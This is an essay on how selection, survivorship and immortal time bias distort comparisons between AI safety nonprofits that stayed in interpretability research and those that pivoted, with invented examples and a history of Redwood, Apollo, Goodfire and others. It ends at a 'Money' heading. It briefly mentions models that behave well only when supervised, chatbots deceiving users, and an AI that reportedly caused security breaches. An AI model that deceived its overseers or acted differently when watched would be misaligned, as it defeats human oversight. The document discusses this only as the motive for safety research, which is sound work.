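# Selection bias in comparing AI interpretability nonprofits that stayed with those that pivoted

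## The comparison between organizations that stayed in interpretability and those that left

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. From about 2021 to 2023, several AI safety nonprofits and start-ups made it a main part of their work. Some have since moved to other research, some have continued, and other organizations have taken it up later. The organizations chose whether to stay or leave, and whatever led them to that choice may also have affected how they fared afterwards, so comparing the two groups may be a biased test of the field. Commentators sometimes treat it as a test anyway, counting a departure against interpretability or an organization's growth in its favour.

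### What interpretability is and why safety organizations took it up

A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots, turns an input into an output using a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so a developer can know that a model answers correctly without knowing how. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that such models were inscrutable black boxes, and he names Chris Olah as one of the first to try to understand them systematically. That work became mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to reverse-engineer the specific mechanisms inside a network.

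Interpretability researchers have an advantage over brain scientists because they can record every intermediate value a network computes (its activations), run the computation again, and alter any part of it to see what changes. *On Optimism for Interpretability*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, bases its case on this access. It argues that all the information is there if researchers can learn how to look for it.

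One simple tool is the probe, a classifier trained on a network's internal activity to detect a single property. In an example from the blog Astral Codex Ten, researchers record a model's activations while it processes many texts about cats, average them, and check whether later activations point in the same direction. The result is limited by the quality of those texts. A more ambitious tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to break the first one's activity into many features, with only a few active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept.

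Other researchers have tried to trace a whole computation. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 paper from Redwood Research, did this for one narrow behavior of GPT-2 small, an early language model, which is predicting "Mary" rather than "John" as the next word in a sentence that mentions both. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) pointed out that even this analysis covers little, since it concerns a single word and doesn't explain why those two names are the candidates at all.

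Interpretability appealed to people worried about AI risk mostly because it might detect deception. If a model learned to behave well only when supervised, its good behaviour in a test would prove little, but examining its internal workings might reveal the problem. Neel Nanda, who later led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, listed 20 ways the research could reduce risk, including audits of a model before release, evidence for regulators, and forecasts of what future systems will be able to do.

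Interpretability was also popular with newcomers. Charbel-Raphaël reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were on interpretability in June 2023, and that Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. According to Astral Codex Ten, the field received tens of millions of dollars after early successes with sparse autoencoders in 2023.

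Organizations that left interpretability moved to work that differs from it mainly in where researchers look. Evaluations test what an AI system can do or tends to do, mostly by observing its behaviour from outside. To check for deception, an evaluator puts the model in a situation that could elicit it and watches what the model does, whereas an interpretability researcher looks for signs of deception in the model's activations. AI control research aims to keep AI systems safe to use even if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Governance work concerns the rules and institutions around developers, such as licensing, auditing and safety standards, and much of it needs no access to a model.

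### The organizations

A pivot here means a lasting change in an organization's main research agenda. A leaver is an organization that once had interpretability as a main agenda and no longer does. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published several interpretability studies and now works mainly on AI control. Conjecture, a London company, began with interpretability and turned to designing AI systems whose reasoning people can follow step by step. Apollo Research, also in London, started with both interpretability and evaluations and is now known mainly for evaluating deceptive behaviour.

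A stayer is an organization that began in interpretability and still does it at the date of comparison. Five of the candidates are nonprofits. Timaeus uses a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a network during training. EleutherAI first became known for releasing open language models and also studies their internals. FAR.AI has interpretability as one of several research programmes. Transluce builds public tools for examining AI systems. Decode Research runs Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse the features that researchers have found inside models. Writers often name Goodfire beside these, though it is a venture-backed company.

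EleutherAI and FAR.AI fit the definition of a stayer poorly because neither began as an interpretability group. Other organizations may be late entrants, which took up interpretability, either at their founding or later, only after the early leavers had decided to leave. Late entrants never faced that decision, so their persistence is weak evidence of what would have happened if the early leavers had stayed.

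Which organizations belong in each group also depends on when the comparison is made. In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël counted Apollo among the places with new, active interpretability teams, so a comparison made that month would have put Apollo with the organizations that stayed. The two groups have also worked together. The 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and Tom McGrath of Goodfire among its authors, and Apollo brought the authors' views together.

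### How writers have used pivots and growth as evidence

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* contains the clearest inference from an organization's departure. Charbel-Raphaël's leading objection to the field is that whatever one wants to do with interpretability, one can probably do better without it. He then adds, "I suspect Redwood Research has stopped doing interpretability for this reason". Although he presents this as a guess, it still lends support to the objection because it suggests to readers that a serious group tried the research and came to the same view.

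This reasoning is circular. Redwood's departure supports the objection only if the guess about why Redwood left is right, and that guess seems likely because of the objection. Nobody needs to guess now, since Redwood's staff have spoken about the organization's history themselves, for instance Shlegeris and Greenblatt in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*. Elsewhere in the post, Charbel-Raphaël writes that Conjecture and Redwood had "partially pivoted", which is a weaker claim than that Redwood had stopped. In the same sentence he notes the new teams at Apollo, DeepMind and OpenAI and the continuing one at Anthropic, which he takes as a sign that too many people work on interpretability. So he counts departures against the field and treats arrivals as evidence that it is overcrowded, which means no movement of organizations could count in its favour.

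Most of the post, including its technical objections, does not depend on Redwood. Charbel-Raphaël revised several of those objections in a later review, writing that sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected and that he now thought progress in interpretability more feasible. He still thought other work should take priority, and part of his evidence was that Apollo "is mostly famous for their non-interpretability works". Fame is a doubtful measure here, because a demonstration that a chatbot will deceive its user makes news more easily than a study of its activations, regardless of which does more for safety.

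A second example concerns a company, Google DeepMind, whose researchers announced in March 2025 that they were giving less priority to sparse autoencoders. Two months later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) opened with that news and argued that funders and laboratories should scale the field down. In the article's newsletter version, DeepMind was deprioritizing "its work on mechanistic interpretability". In the version on the website of AI Frontiers, the magazine that published it, DeepMind's researchers were deprioritizing only sparse autoencoders, "their leading approach". The newsletter wording describes a laboratory leaving the field rather than putting aside a tool.

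The team's next step fits the narrower wording. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's own statement, describes a pivot from completely reverse-engineering networks towards problems on which researchers can measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the same change as a way to have an impact through interpretability. By the definitions above, the team has not left interpretability.

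Hendrycks and Hiscott had better evidence than the decision itself, because DeepMind had reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Given that published result, the decision that followed adds only a little evidence about the method. It shows that people who knew the work from inside, perhaps including results they never published, thought the finding serious enough to act on. Hendrycks also has a stake, since the article recommends representation engineering, an approach he has worked on. That approach looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons, so it too is research on a network's internals, and the article is not a case against all interpretability.

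*Reasons for my pessimism about mechanistic interpretability*, a short blog post, cites the same decision as a sign that the research is harder than people expect. It draws a more modest conclusion, that pivots are normal but the field does not have time for many of them if very capable AI is coming soon.

An interpretability company's growth doesn't show that its tools could expose a deceptive model. In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced that the company had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. An unsigned company profile, *Goodfire*, calls this a milestone that validates the category, because Goodfire was the first interpretability company to reach a billion-dollar valuation. The profile is a weak source, but its inference is a natural one. However, investors were pricing the company's expected earnings, and customers may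 pay for tools that help them adjust a model's behaviour whether or not those tools could ever detect deception.

The Information has since reported a larger figure in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. According to the article, OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to work out how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. These talks are better evidence of demand than a funding round, because OpenAI had a specific problem it wanted explained, but they don't show whether Goodfire could have explained it.

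Each of these writers compared the two groups of organizations and drew the inference in a sentence or two, while arguing for a different conclusion.

### Three questions in one comparison

Comparing stayers with leavers is difficult partly because a single comparison seems to answer several questions. Each question needs its own counterfactual, a description of what would have happened otherwise.

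Whether interpretability works is a question about methods, and it can be tested without comparing organizations that stayed with those that left. The test is to compare interpretability with what people achieve on the same task and model, with similar effort, without using the model's internals. DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders against a baseline in this way. In a later review, Charbel-Raphaël challenges interpretability on the same terms, saying he cannot name one mechanistic technique that beats the older alternatives on a realistic task with a practical goal.

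Researchers disagree about what "works" should mean. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such tests select the work that beat the baseline, which may not be the work that produced understanding. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 reply to Charbel-Raphaël that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that interpretability is the best bet for a principled understanding of how neural networks work. If he is right, the field should be judged against a future without it, and comparing organizations that are only a few years old can't show what that future would be like. Short-term opinions of the field have also shifted. Astral Codex Ten describes high spirits in 2023, confusion and misery by 2024–2025, and renewed excitement since.

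To judge whether an organization was wise to leave interpretability, we would have to compare it with the same organization had it stayed. For Redwood, that means Redwood continuing with interpretability with the staff, money and information it had on the day it decided, rather than Timaeus. Whether leaving was wise is also a separate question from whether interpretability works. Redwood might have been right to leave even if interpretability works well, because its people were better at something else or other groups were already doing the work. If interpretability fails, a particular departure might still have been a mistake because the new agenda turned out worse than the old one. A decision can also be sensible given what people knew at the time and still end badly.

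A funder deciding whether to back the next interpretability nonprofit instead needs to know what one more grant would add, compared with the best other use of the money, and whether the research would go ahead without it. A grant may change little if investors will pay Goodfire to do similar work, but it may change a good deal if it funds research that investors won't pay for because it isn't commercially useful. The size of the field matters too. Ngo, who called interpretability the best bet, agreed with Charbel-Raphaël in the same comment that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. These views are consistent, because a field can be valuable even if one more person would add little to it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, from a Stanford researcher, makes the related point that someone who would rather wait and see should still hope that somebody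 else takes the opposite course.

### The terms of the problem

The statistical ideas behind these doubts are ordinary, and a running club can illustrate them. Suppose some members switch from running to swimming. A year later, the club's secretary finds that the runners are fitter than the swimmers and concludes that the swimmers should have kept running.

That follows only if the runners are a control group, meaning that they show what would have happened to the swimmers if they had kept running. They probably are not. Many of the swimmers changed sport because they had bad knees, which would have made them less fit a year later whichever sport they chose. Bad knees are a confounder, a factor that influences both the choice to stay or leave and the later outcome. The secretary's mistake is selection bias, error that arises when the way cases enter a group or sample is related to the outcome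 studied. If the secretary had assigned each member a sport by coin toss at the start, chance would have spread the bad knees between the two sports, and in a large club the comparison would have been fair.

Another problem is that the membership list omits former members who kept running until an injury forced them to give up all sport, so the secretary counts only the runners who avoided such an injury. This is survivorship bias, a selection bias caused by observing only the cases that lasted.

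Redwood and Conjecture did not leave interpretability at random. An organization that was short of computing power, or whose staff were losing interest, might have been more likely to leave and also less likely to produce good interpretability research had it stayed. A list of today's interpretability nonprofits also omits any group that stayed with the subject until it ran out of money and closed.

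## How selection can create a difference where there is none

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Twenty organizations start in interpretability. Ten are well resourced, with money, experienced staff and plenty of compute (computing power for running and studying AI models), and ten are under-resourced. Success can be defined in any way, as long as the same measure applies to all twenty. Each well-resourced organization has a 60% chance of success and each under-resourced one has a 20% chance. By assumption, these chances are the same whether an organization stays in interpretability or leaves for other research.

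Suppose 80% of the well-resourced organizations stay and 20% of the under-resourced ones do, perhaps because interpretability experiments need expensive hardware. The numbers of successes below are long-run averages, so some are fractions.

| | Stayers | Successes among stayers | Leavers | Successes among leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well resourced | 8 | 4.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Under-resourced | 2 | 0.4 | 8 | 1.6 |
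| All | 10 | 5.2 (52%) | 10 | 2.8 (28%) |

In the bottom row, stayers succeed nearly twice as often as leavers, but the gap disappears when we compare organizations with similar resources. Well-resourced organizations succeed 60% of the time whether they stay or leave, and under-resourced ones 20% of the time.

The gap in success rates is the product of two differences. Well-resourced organizations make up 80% of the stayers but 20% of the leavers, a difference of 60 percentage points, and they are 40 points more likely to succeed. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.4 gives 0.24, the gap between the stayers' 52% success rate and the leavers' 28%. If resources had no effect on success, or if both kinds of organization stayed at the same rate, one of the differences would be zero and so would the gap.

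Comparing like with like works this well only if the observer knows which organizations are well resourced. Suppose he guesses from outside and misclassifies one in five of each kind. Among the organizations he believes to be well resourced, stayers then succeed about 58% of the time and leavers 40%. Among those he believes to be under-resourced, the figures are 40% and about 22%. A gap of roughly 18 points remains in both groups, so comparing within them removes only about a quarter of the bias, even though his guesses are fairly good.

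The same selection can hide a real effect. If leaving raised every organization's chance of success in the example by 20 points, to 80% for the well resourced and 40% for the rest, leavers would succeed 48% of the time on average and stayers would still succeed 52% of the time. Stayers would look slightly better even though leaving would be the better choice for all twenty organizations. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

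### Closures and late entrants

So far the observer has seen all twenty organizations. In the original version, 4.8 of the ten stayers fail on average. If half of those failures shut down before the observer counts them, 7.6 stayers remain visible and 5.2 of them are successes, a rate of about 68%. The rate rose because some failures dropped out of the count, even though no surviving organization did better than before.

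This calculation assumes that failed leavers stay visible, which is plausible if the observer compiles the two lists differently. He might find stayers by looking for groups that publish interpretability research today, and leavers by remembering which groups used to. If half of the failed leavers were also missing from his list, the leavers' rate would rise to about 44% and the gap would return to roughly 25 points, but both rates would be too high.

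Finance researchers have measured this bias in mutual funds, whose returns are public. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) covers 2,071 American stock funds that operated between 1962 and 1995. By the end, 725 of them had disappeared, mostly through mergers and liquidations, and these had trailed the survivors by about 4% a year. The researchers compared the average return of the survivors with the average for all funds, over every possible period of a given length. Leaving out the funds that had disappeared raised the average annual return by 0.07 percentage points in one-year samples, 0.37 points in five-year samples and about one point in samples longer than 15 years. Rohleder, Scholz and Wilkens, cited in *The Perils of Advocacy* (2023), made a higher estimate of 1.57 points for funds between 1993 and 2006.

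The bias grows with time because managers tend to close a fund after several bad years rather than one. Last year's return has counted in few closure decisions, whereas an old return appears in the survivors' record only if the fund survived every decision in which that return counted. If nonprofits also tend to close after several disappointing years, a comparison made long after the pivots will contain more survivorship bias than one made soon after. The size of the bias doesn't carry over from funds to nonprofits, however. Only 3.6% of the funds disappeared in an average year, while the invented example loses almost a quarter of its stayers, all of them failures.

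Carhart and colleagues also found that looking only at surviving funds weakened the evidence that good funds go on doing well. They explain that when survival depends on several years of returns, the funds that disappear are mostly those that did badly and then did badly again. Funds that did badly and recovered remain, so the survivors' histories contain too many recoveries. A list of surviving interpretability groups could contain too many recoveries for the same reason, and a reader might conclude that patience after early disappointment usually works.

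Late entrants also complicate the comparison. Suppose five new organizations take up interpretability after the early leavers have gone, each with a 60% chance of success. The visible interpretability group grows from 7.6 to 12.6 organizations, about 40% of them late entrants. The group's success rate falls only from 68% to 65%, but none of the late entrants faced the original choice, and their results reflect the tools and funding of a later period. They also make it harder to see how many organizations stopped doing interpretability. The observer finds about 13 interpretability organizations and ten leavers, although fewer than eight of the original twenty are still doing interpretability.

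The stayers have looked better so far only because well-resourced organizations were more likely to stay. The opposite is just as easy to imagine, since an organization with money and a large staff can build a second line of research, while a small one may have only the skills it started with. If 20% of the well-resourced organizations and 80% of the others stay, the original figures are reversed, and leavers succeed 52% of the time and stayers 28%. The observer would now conclude that leaving was wise, again without basis.

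Closures and late entrants then partly hide the mistake. If half of the failed stayers shut down, the visible stayers' rate rises from 28% to about 44%, and adding the five late entrants raises it to 51%, almost the same as the leavers' 52%. An observer might conclude from the similar rates that the comparison was fair, when in fact several errors have cancelled out.

### Why risky choices look good among survivors

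In the example so far, closures depended only on whether an organization had failed. Survivorship has a further effect if some strategies produce more extreme results than others. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organizations learn, analyzed this effect among companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). He argues that organizations learn by watching other organizations, but can watch only the survivors of a process that has already eliminated a large part of the population. Books and the business press make this worse by concentrating on successful firms. A risky practice that is unrelated to performance among all firms may therefore seem to improve performance among the survivors.

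The same twenty invented organizations can illustrate the mechanism if we ignore their resources. Ten follow a cautious plan that always scores 5 points out of 10. Ten follow a bold plan that scores 10 half the time and 0 the other half, so both plans average 5 points. Any organization that scores 0 closes. The observer now finds ten cautious organizations with 5 points each and five bold ones with 10, and concludes that boldness doubles performance. Carhart and colleagues describe the same effect in finance, where the surviving funds with more volatile returns have higher average returns than the other survivors.

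Denrell also argues that people who observe existing firms will find that concentrating resources on one thing looks better than spreading them. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, gives his example of the popular advice to focus on a single core business. Many successful companies have done so, but Denrell points to Kodak and Xerox as evidence that focused companies can also do very badly. A nonprofit that commits its whole staff to interpretability takes a similar gamble, and if the gamble fails, the nonprofit may no longer exist to be studied.

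Survivorship bias favours whichever choice produced the wider range of results, and that isn't always staying. Moving an entire organization to an untested agenda is also a gamble, and it may be the larger one. To tell which group the bias helps, an observer would need to know the range of results for each, including the failures.

Hindsight can distort a comparison even when information about failures is available. Krakovsky reports that the idea came to Denrell during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. Denrell thought the same qualities were necessary to fail spectacularly, because a persuasive founder with a bad idea can spend a lot of other people's money. Denrell adds that people tend to call the same behaviour visionary if it turned out well and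 reckless if it didn't. An organization that stayed in interpretability could likewise look either committed or stubborn, depending on results that nobody could have known when it decided to stay.

*Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) suggests how misleading lists of successful organizations can be. It compared the return on assets of 209 firms, named in a few well-known books on corporate success, with that of their peers. After allowing for the tendency of a firm's results to carry over from one year to the next, only nine had done significantly better. This doesn't prove that the other 200 were just lucky. The sample of books was small and unscientific, the books often measured success differently, and by the study's own account, survivorship affects its data too.

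Lasting a long time is not always good evidence that a group is skilled. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) shows this with a simulation of 50 firms. Each firm's performance is the sum of its skill, which is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its luck, which is drawn once and never changes. In every round, the worst-performing 10% of firms disappear and new ones replace them. If luck follows a bell curve, the share of skilled firms rises over time. If extreme luck is much more common than a bell curve allows, the share rises at first and then falls back almost to the 50% at which it began. Only firms with extremely high scores survive that many rounds, and such scores are far more likely to come from extreme luck than from one extra point of skill.

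The simulated decline in the share of skilled firms depends on luck that lasts. When the researchers gave every firm new luck in each round, the share kept rising. Early luck could last in AI safety too, since a large founding grant or a well-known first employee may help an organization for years. But the simulated decline takes many rounds of selection, and interpretability nonprofits are only a few years old and have been through few. The simulation is better evidence that an organization's age doesn't measure its skill than that nothing can be inferred from survival.

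Choosing to study interpretability creates a similar problem. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* (Denrell and Kovács, 2015) uses simulations and the text archive of the *New York Times* to show that studying only practices that were once popular biases estimates of what makes a practice popular. Writers compare stayers and leavers in interpretability because the field attracted attention. Hardly anyone compares them in safety agendas that never became popular, so interpretability alone is a poor guide to whether organizations generally do better by keeping to their first agenda.

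### When an organization counts as having stayed

A further bias, which epidemiologists call immortal time bias, comes from the meaning of "stayed". *Immortal time bias in pharmaco-epidemiology* (2008) defines immortal time as a span of follow-up in which the outcome could not occur because of how the researchers defined the treated group. Epidemiologists first identified the bias in the 1970s in studies of heart transplants, where patients had to survive until they received a heart to count as recipients.

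The best-known case is a 2001 study by Redelmeier and Singh, which reported that Academy Award winners lived almost four years longer than less successful performers. According to McGill University's *McGill researchers debunk Oscar winner longevity bonus*, the study compared 235 winners with 527 nominees who never won and 887 performers who were never nominated, and treated the winners as winners from birth. But an actor who died before winning could never join that group, so none of the winners could have died in the years before their first award, yet those years counted toward the winners' survival. When James Hanley and two graduate students at McGill corrected for this in *Do OSCAR winners live longer than less successful peers?* (2006), the advantage shrank to about one year, too little to distinguish from chance.

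Staying in interpretability is like winning the award, because an organization has to survive long enough to qualify. An organization counts as a leaver from the day it pivots, even if it closes a year later, but it counts as a stayer only if it lasts until the date of the count. The time between a stayer's founding and that date is immortal, because an organization that closed during it would not be on the list of stayers. Every stayer has therefore survived to the date of the count by definition.

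The size of the error depends on how the observer counts organizations that closed while still doing interpretability. If he leaves them out, the stayers in the original invented example succeed 68% of the time, as before. But a careless observer could count them as leavers, since they no longer do interpretability. Moving the 2.4 closed organizations to the leavers lowers the leavers' success rate from 28% to about 23% and widens the gap to 46 points. The figures would be the same if those organizations had pivoted shortly before the count and failed anyway. This could realistically happen, because, as Krakovsky notes, companies with unsuccessful strategies either go out of business or change their approach.

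An observer could also count every closed interpretability group as a stayer because it never pivoted. The bias may then favour the groups that pivoted, since a group has to last long enough to do so. Any group that closes before then would count as a failed stayer, even if it would have pivoted a few months later.

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version of the same classification error. If researchers look back and compare elderly lung cancer patients who had surgery within six months of diagnosis with those who didn't, anyone who died while waiting for an operation is counted in the group without surgery, which makes surgery look better than it is. The paper cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting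 points.

The differences that selection creates can also be large. For one ovarian cancer chemotherapy, an analysis with immortal time bias gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, which would mean that treated patients died at a little over half the rate of the others. When the same researchers imitated the design of a randomized trial, the ratio was 1.12, with a margin of error that included no effect, so the apparent benefit had come from how they first sorted the patients.

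Starting follow-up later does not fully solve the problem. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025) explain why in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, using an imaginary study of whether a Nobel Prize prolongs life. Researchers could follow each winner from the day of the award, which excludes the years the winner had to survive to receive it. The winners would still have been healthy enough to live until the award, while the scientists in the comparison group would not have had to meet that condition. Judging stayers only by what they achieved after a certain date has the same flaw, because weaker organizations may have closed before that date.

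Applying the condition to both groups, by comparing only organizations that exist today, doesn't help either. Yang and colleagues consider a study restricted to scientists who reached the age of 75. If the prize prolongs life, winners with another serious threat to their health are more likely to reach 75 than other scientists with the same threat. The surviving winners are then less healthy in other respects, and the prize looks less beneficial than it is. Similarly, if interpretability helped organizations survive, some weak stayers would exist today only because of that help, and a comparison of survivors would underestimate that benefit.

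Comparing only organizations that are already established can also create a false difference. Hansford and colleagues give the example of hormone replacement therapy, which seemed to protect women from heart disease when researchers compared current users with non-users. A randomized trial later found that starting the therapy increased the risk. Other researchers reanalyzed the original data, comparing women who started the therapy with women who didn't, and also found an increase. Women whom the hormones had already harmed were less likely to be among the current users. A list of established interpretability groups can similarly miss those that tried the research and soon failed at it.

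Correcting a bias does not show that the true effect is zero. Whether winning an Oscar prolongs life, for instance, remains an open question. *Long-term mortality of academy award winning actors and actresses*, a later analysis that accounted for when each performer won, still found a relative survival advantage of 41% for winners, so immortal time may have exaggerated a real difference in the first study. Similarly, even if a comparison between stayers and leavers is flawed, one choice may really have been better.

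### What eight organizations can show

The groups would be very small even without selection. Suppose, in another invented example, that an observer finds five stayers that all succeeded and three leavers that all failed. This is the clearest difference these eight organizations could show. If the five successes and three failures were assigned at random, there would be 56 ways to choose which five organizations succeeded, and only one would give every success to the stayers. The probability of this result by chance is therefore 1/56, or about 0.018, which is below the 0.05 threshold that researchers often use.

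Changing one outcome raises the probability above that threshold. If one of the stayers has failed, there are four successes and four failures, which can be distributed among the eight organisations in 70 ways. In five of those, all four successes go to stayers, so the probability is 5/70, or about 0.071. Both figures are one-sided because they count only results at least this favourable to the stayers. An observer who would have been equally struck by a result favouring the leavers should use a two-sided test, which gives larger probabilities when an equally extreme result in the other direction is possible.

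Reclassifying an organization has as much effect as changing its outcome. If one of the successful stayers in the perfect result was really a leaver, there are four stayers, all successful, and four leavers, one of them successful. The probability is again 4/56, or about 0.071. If the observer instead drops two successful stayers because they did not begin in interpretability, three successful stayers and three unsuccessful leavers remain, and the probability is 1/20, or 0.05. Classifying real organizations depends on the public record, but with numbers this small, a single doubtful case can decide whether the result looks convincing.

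The observer may also have several measures of success, such as funding, publications, influence on AI companies and influence on policy. Suppose that five of the eight organizations succeed on each measure and that the four measures are independent. The probability that at least one of them separates stayers from leavers perfectly by chance alone is then about 7%. So 1/56 is too low a probability to use if the observer picked the measure after noticing the pattern.

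Chance can also hide the bias that selection creates. In the first version of the invented example, stayers succeed 52% of the time and leavers 28%, but these are averages over many repetitions. In a single set of twenty organizations, the leavers have about a one in six chance of doing at least as well as the stayers. Two observers who studied different sets could reach opposite conclusions, even if selection worked the same way in both.

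Including more organizations would help rule out chance, but not selection. The probability of 1/56 assumes that all eight organizations were equally likely to succeed, which is not true when organizations choose their own group for reasons connected with success. With 200 organizations in the same proportions as the original twenty, the gap between 52% and 28% would typically have a probability well below 0.01 under chance, even though staying had no effect on any of them.

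## What the public record shows about founding dates, founders, money and compute

The invented organizations differed only in their resources, while real ones differ in several ways. The public record on each real organization consists mainly of launch announcements, grant summaries a few lines long and company publicity, but it still shows large differences in age, experience and money. Any of these could have affected both an organization's decision to stay in interpretability and its later results.

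### Founding dates

Apollo's start is the easiest to date. Marius Hobbhahn introduced the organization in *Announcing Apollo Research* (2023) on 30 May 2023. Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), published in December 2024, is consistent with that date. Timaeus's launch post includes a joke about DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI unveiled in September 2023, so the post can't be from before that month. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, dates Goodfire to June 2024. SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, a conference biography, dates Transluce's launch to October 2024.

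For some of the older organizations, a grant shows only the latest possible founding date. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, mentions support for Redwood in 2021. Conjecture appears in Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* from April 2023, and FAR.AI appears in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Interpretability Research*, a copy of a grant record from March 2023. In the tables below, "unsourced" means that none of the named records gives the fact, not that the value is zero.

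| Organization | Start | Legal form | Founders' earlier posts | First interpretability work | Source for the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Unsourced | Nonprofit | Unsourced | Date unsourced; not its original purpose | None |
| Redwood | By 2021 | Nonprofit | Unsourced | By 2022, when it published its GPT-2 small study | Open Philanthropy |
| Conjecture | By April 2023 | Company | Unsourced | At its founding; date unsourced | Open Philanthropy |
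| FAR.AI | By March 2023 | Nonprofit | Unsourced | By March 2023; not its original purpose | Longterm Wiki |
| Apollo | May 2023 | Nonprofit project; public benefit corporation since January 2026 | Unsourced | Part of its first agenda | Hobbhahn |
| Timaeus | September 2023 at the earliest | Nonprofit | Health-technology founder; chief technology officer of a trading firm; doctoral student | Its first agenda | Timaeus |
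| Goodfire | June 2024 | Venture-backed company | DeepMind interpretability researcher; two people from a recruitment start-up | Its first agenda | Contrary Research |
| Transluce | October 2024 | Nonprofit | Berkeley professor; MIT research scientist | Tools released at launch | SCAI |
| Decode Research | Unsourced | Nonprofit | Unsourced | Neuronpedia; date unsourced | None |

The younger organizations had an easier start. According to Contrary Research, sparse autoencoders were first used to interpret AI models in late 2022. The results that drew money into the field came in 2023, and Redwood chose its first projects without those results. Its 2022 study examined GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million weights. Goodfire's first product, released in December 2024, applied sparse autoencoders to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has more than 500 times as many.

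Goodfire could do this because anyone can download the weights of Llama, an open-weight model, and record its activations. Outside groups normally can't do that with a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Transluce launched with tools that worked on Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released about three months earlier, and promised to analyze the most capable open-weight models first. One reader asked how the tools would work on GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

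Success at Goodfire or Transluce would therefore be only weak evidence that Redwood should have stayed in interpretability. Redwood would have had to pay its staff for years before these methods and models arrived, and nobody could be sure in 2022 that they would arrive. Younger groups could also read what the older ones had published, including their disappointing results.

Timaeus gained less from sparse autoencoders, because its first agenda was to detect abrupt changes in a network during training, beginning with small systems. But its launch post also appeared after August 2023, when Charbel-Raphaël wrote that Redwood and Conjecture had already partially pivoted. By the definitions used here, Timaeus, Goodfire and Transluce are all late entrants compared with Redwood and Conjecture. The control group for those two may be empty, because EleutherAI and FAR.AI are doubtful as stayers, and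 Decode Research, the only other group that might have faced the same choice at the same time, has no sourced start date.

Apollo is different because it still had an active interpretability team in August 2023. Timaeus is about the same age and could serve as a stayer in a comparison with Apollo alone.

### The founders' experience

Transluce and Goodfire both had established researchers among their founders. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs Transluce, is an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and a former OpenAI research scientist. His co-founder Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT, had already founded two nonprofits, according to a Transluce fundraising appeal. Tom McGrath of Goodfire had co-founded DeepMind's interpretability team. His co-founders, Eric Ho and Dan Balsam, came from RippleMatch, a recruitment start-up that Ho founded in 2016. Goodfire also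 lists professors on leave and founding members of OpenAI's interpretability work among its staff.

Timaeus's core team was more junior in research, though not in business. Jesse Hoogland had a master's degree in theoretical physics and had co-founded a health-technology company. Stan van Wingerden had been chief technology officer of a trading firm, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was still a doctoral student. Their agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne. The launch post does not list him in the core team, so grading organizations by their founders' positions would miss the person whose expertise mattered most.

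A first-time founder can be a senior researcher. McGrath had led a research team at DeepMind and has no earlier company in the public record. Ho and Hoogland had founded companies but had never led a research team at an AI laboratory.

A founder's experience could affect both whether a nonprofit stays in interpretability and what it produces. A former team lead probably chooses better projects and recruits better people, which would help on any agenda. They also have more to lose by changing fields, because much of their knowledge is specific to interpretability. Senior founders might therefore stay and succeed more often even if interpretability were no better than the alternatives. Experience could also make founders less likely to stay. A professor with a secure post can abandon a failing project at little personal risk, while a young founder may feel bound to the plan that won the first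 grant.

A senior researcher's reputation can also contribute to what an observer counts as an organization's success. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that, in OpenAI's talks with Goodfire, OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire. Some of Goodfire's appeal to a buyer may come from whom it could hire rather than from having persisted with interpretability.

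The two organizations with the clearest senior research leadership both began in 2024, when better methods and models were available. Nobody can separate the effect of the founders' experience from the effect of better methods and models, because there are only nine organizations and no sourced earlier positions for the founders of six of them.

### Money

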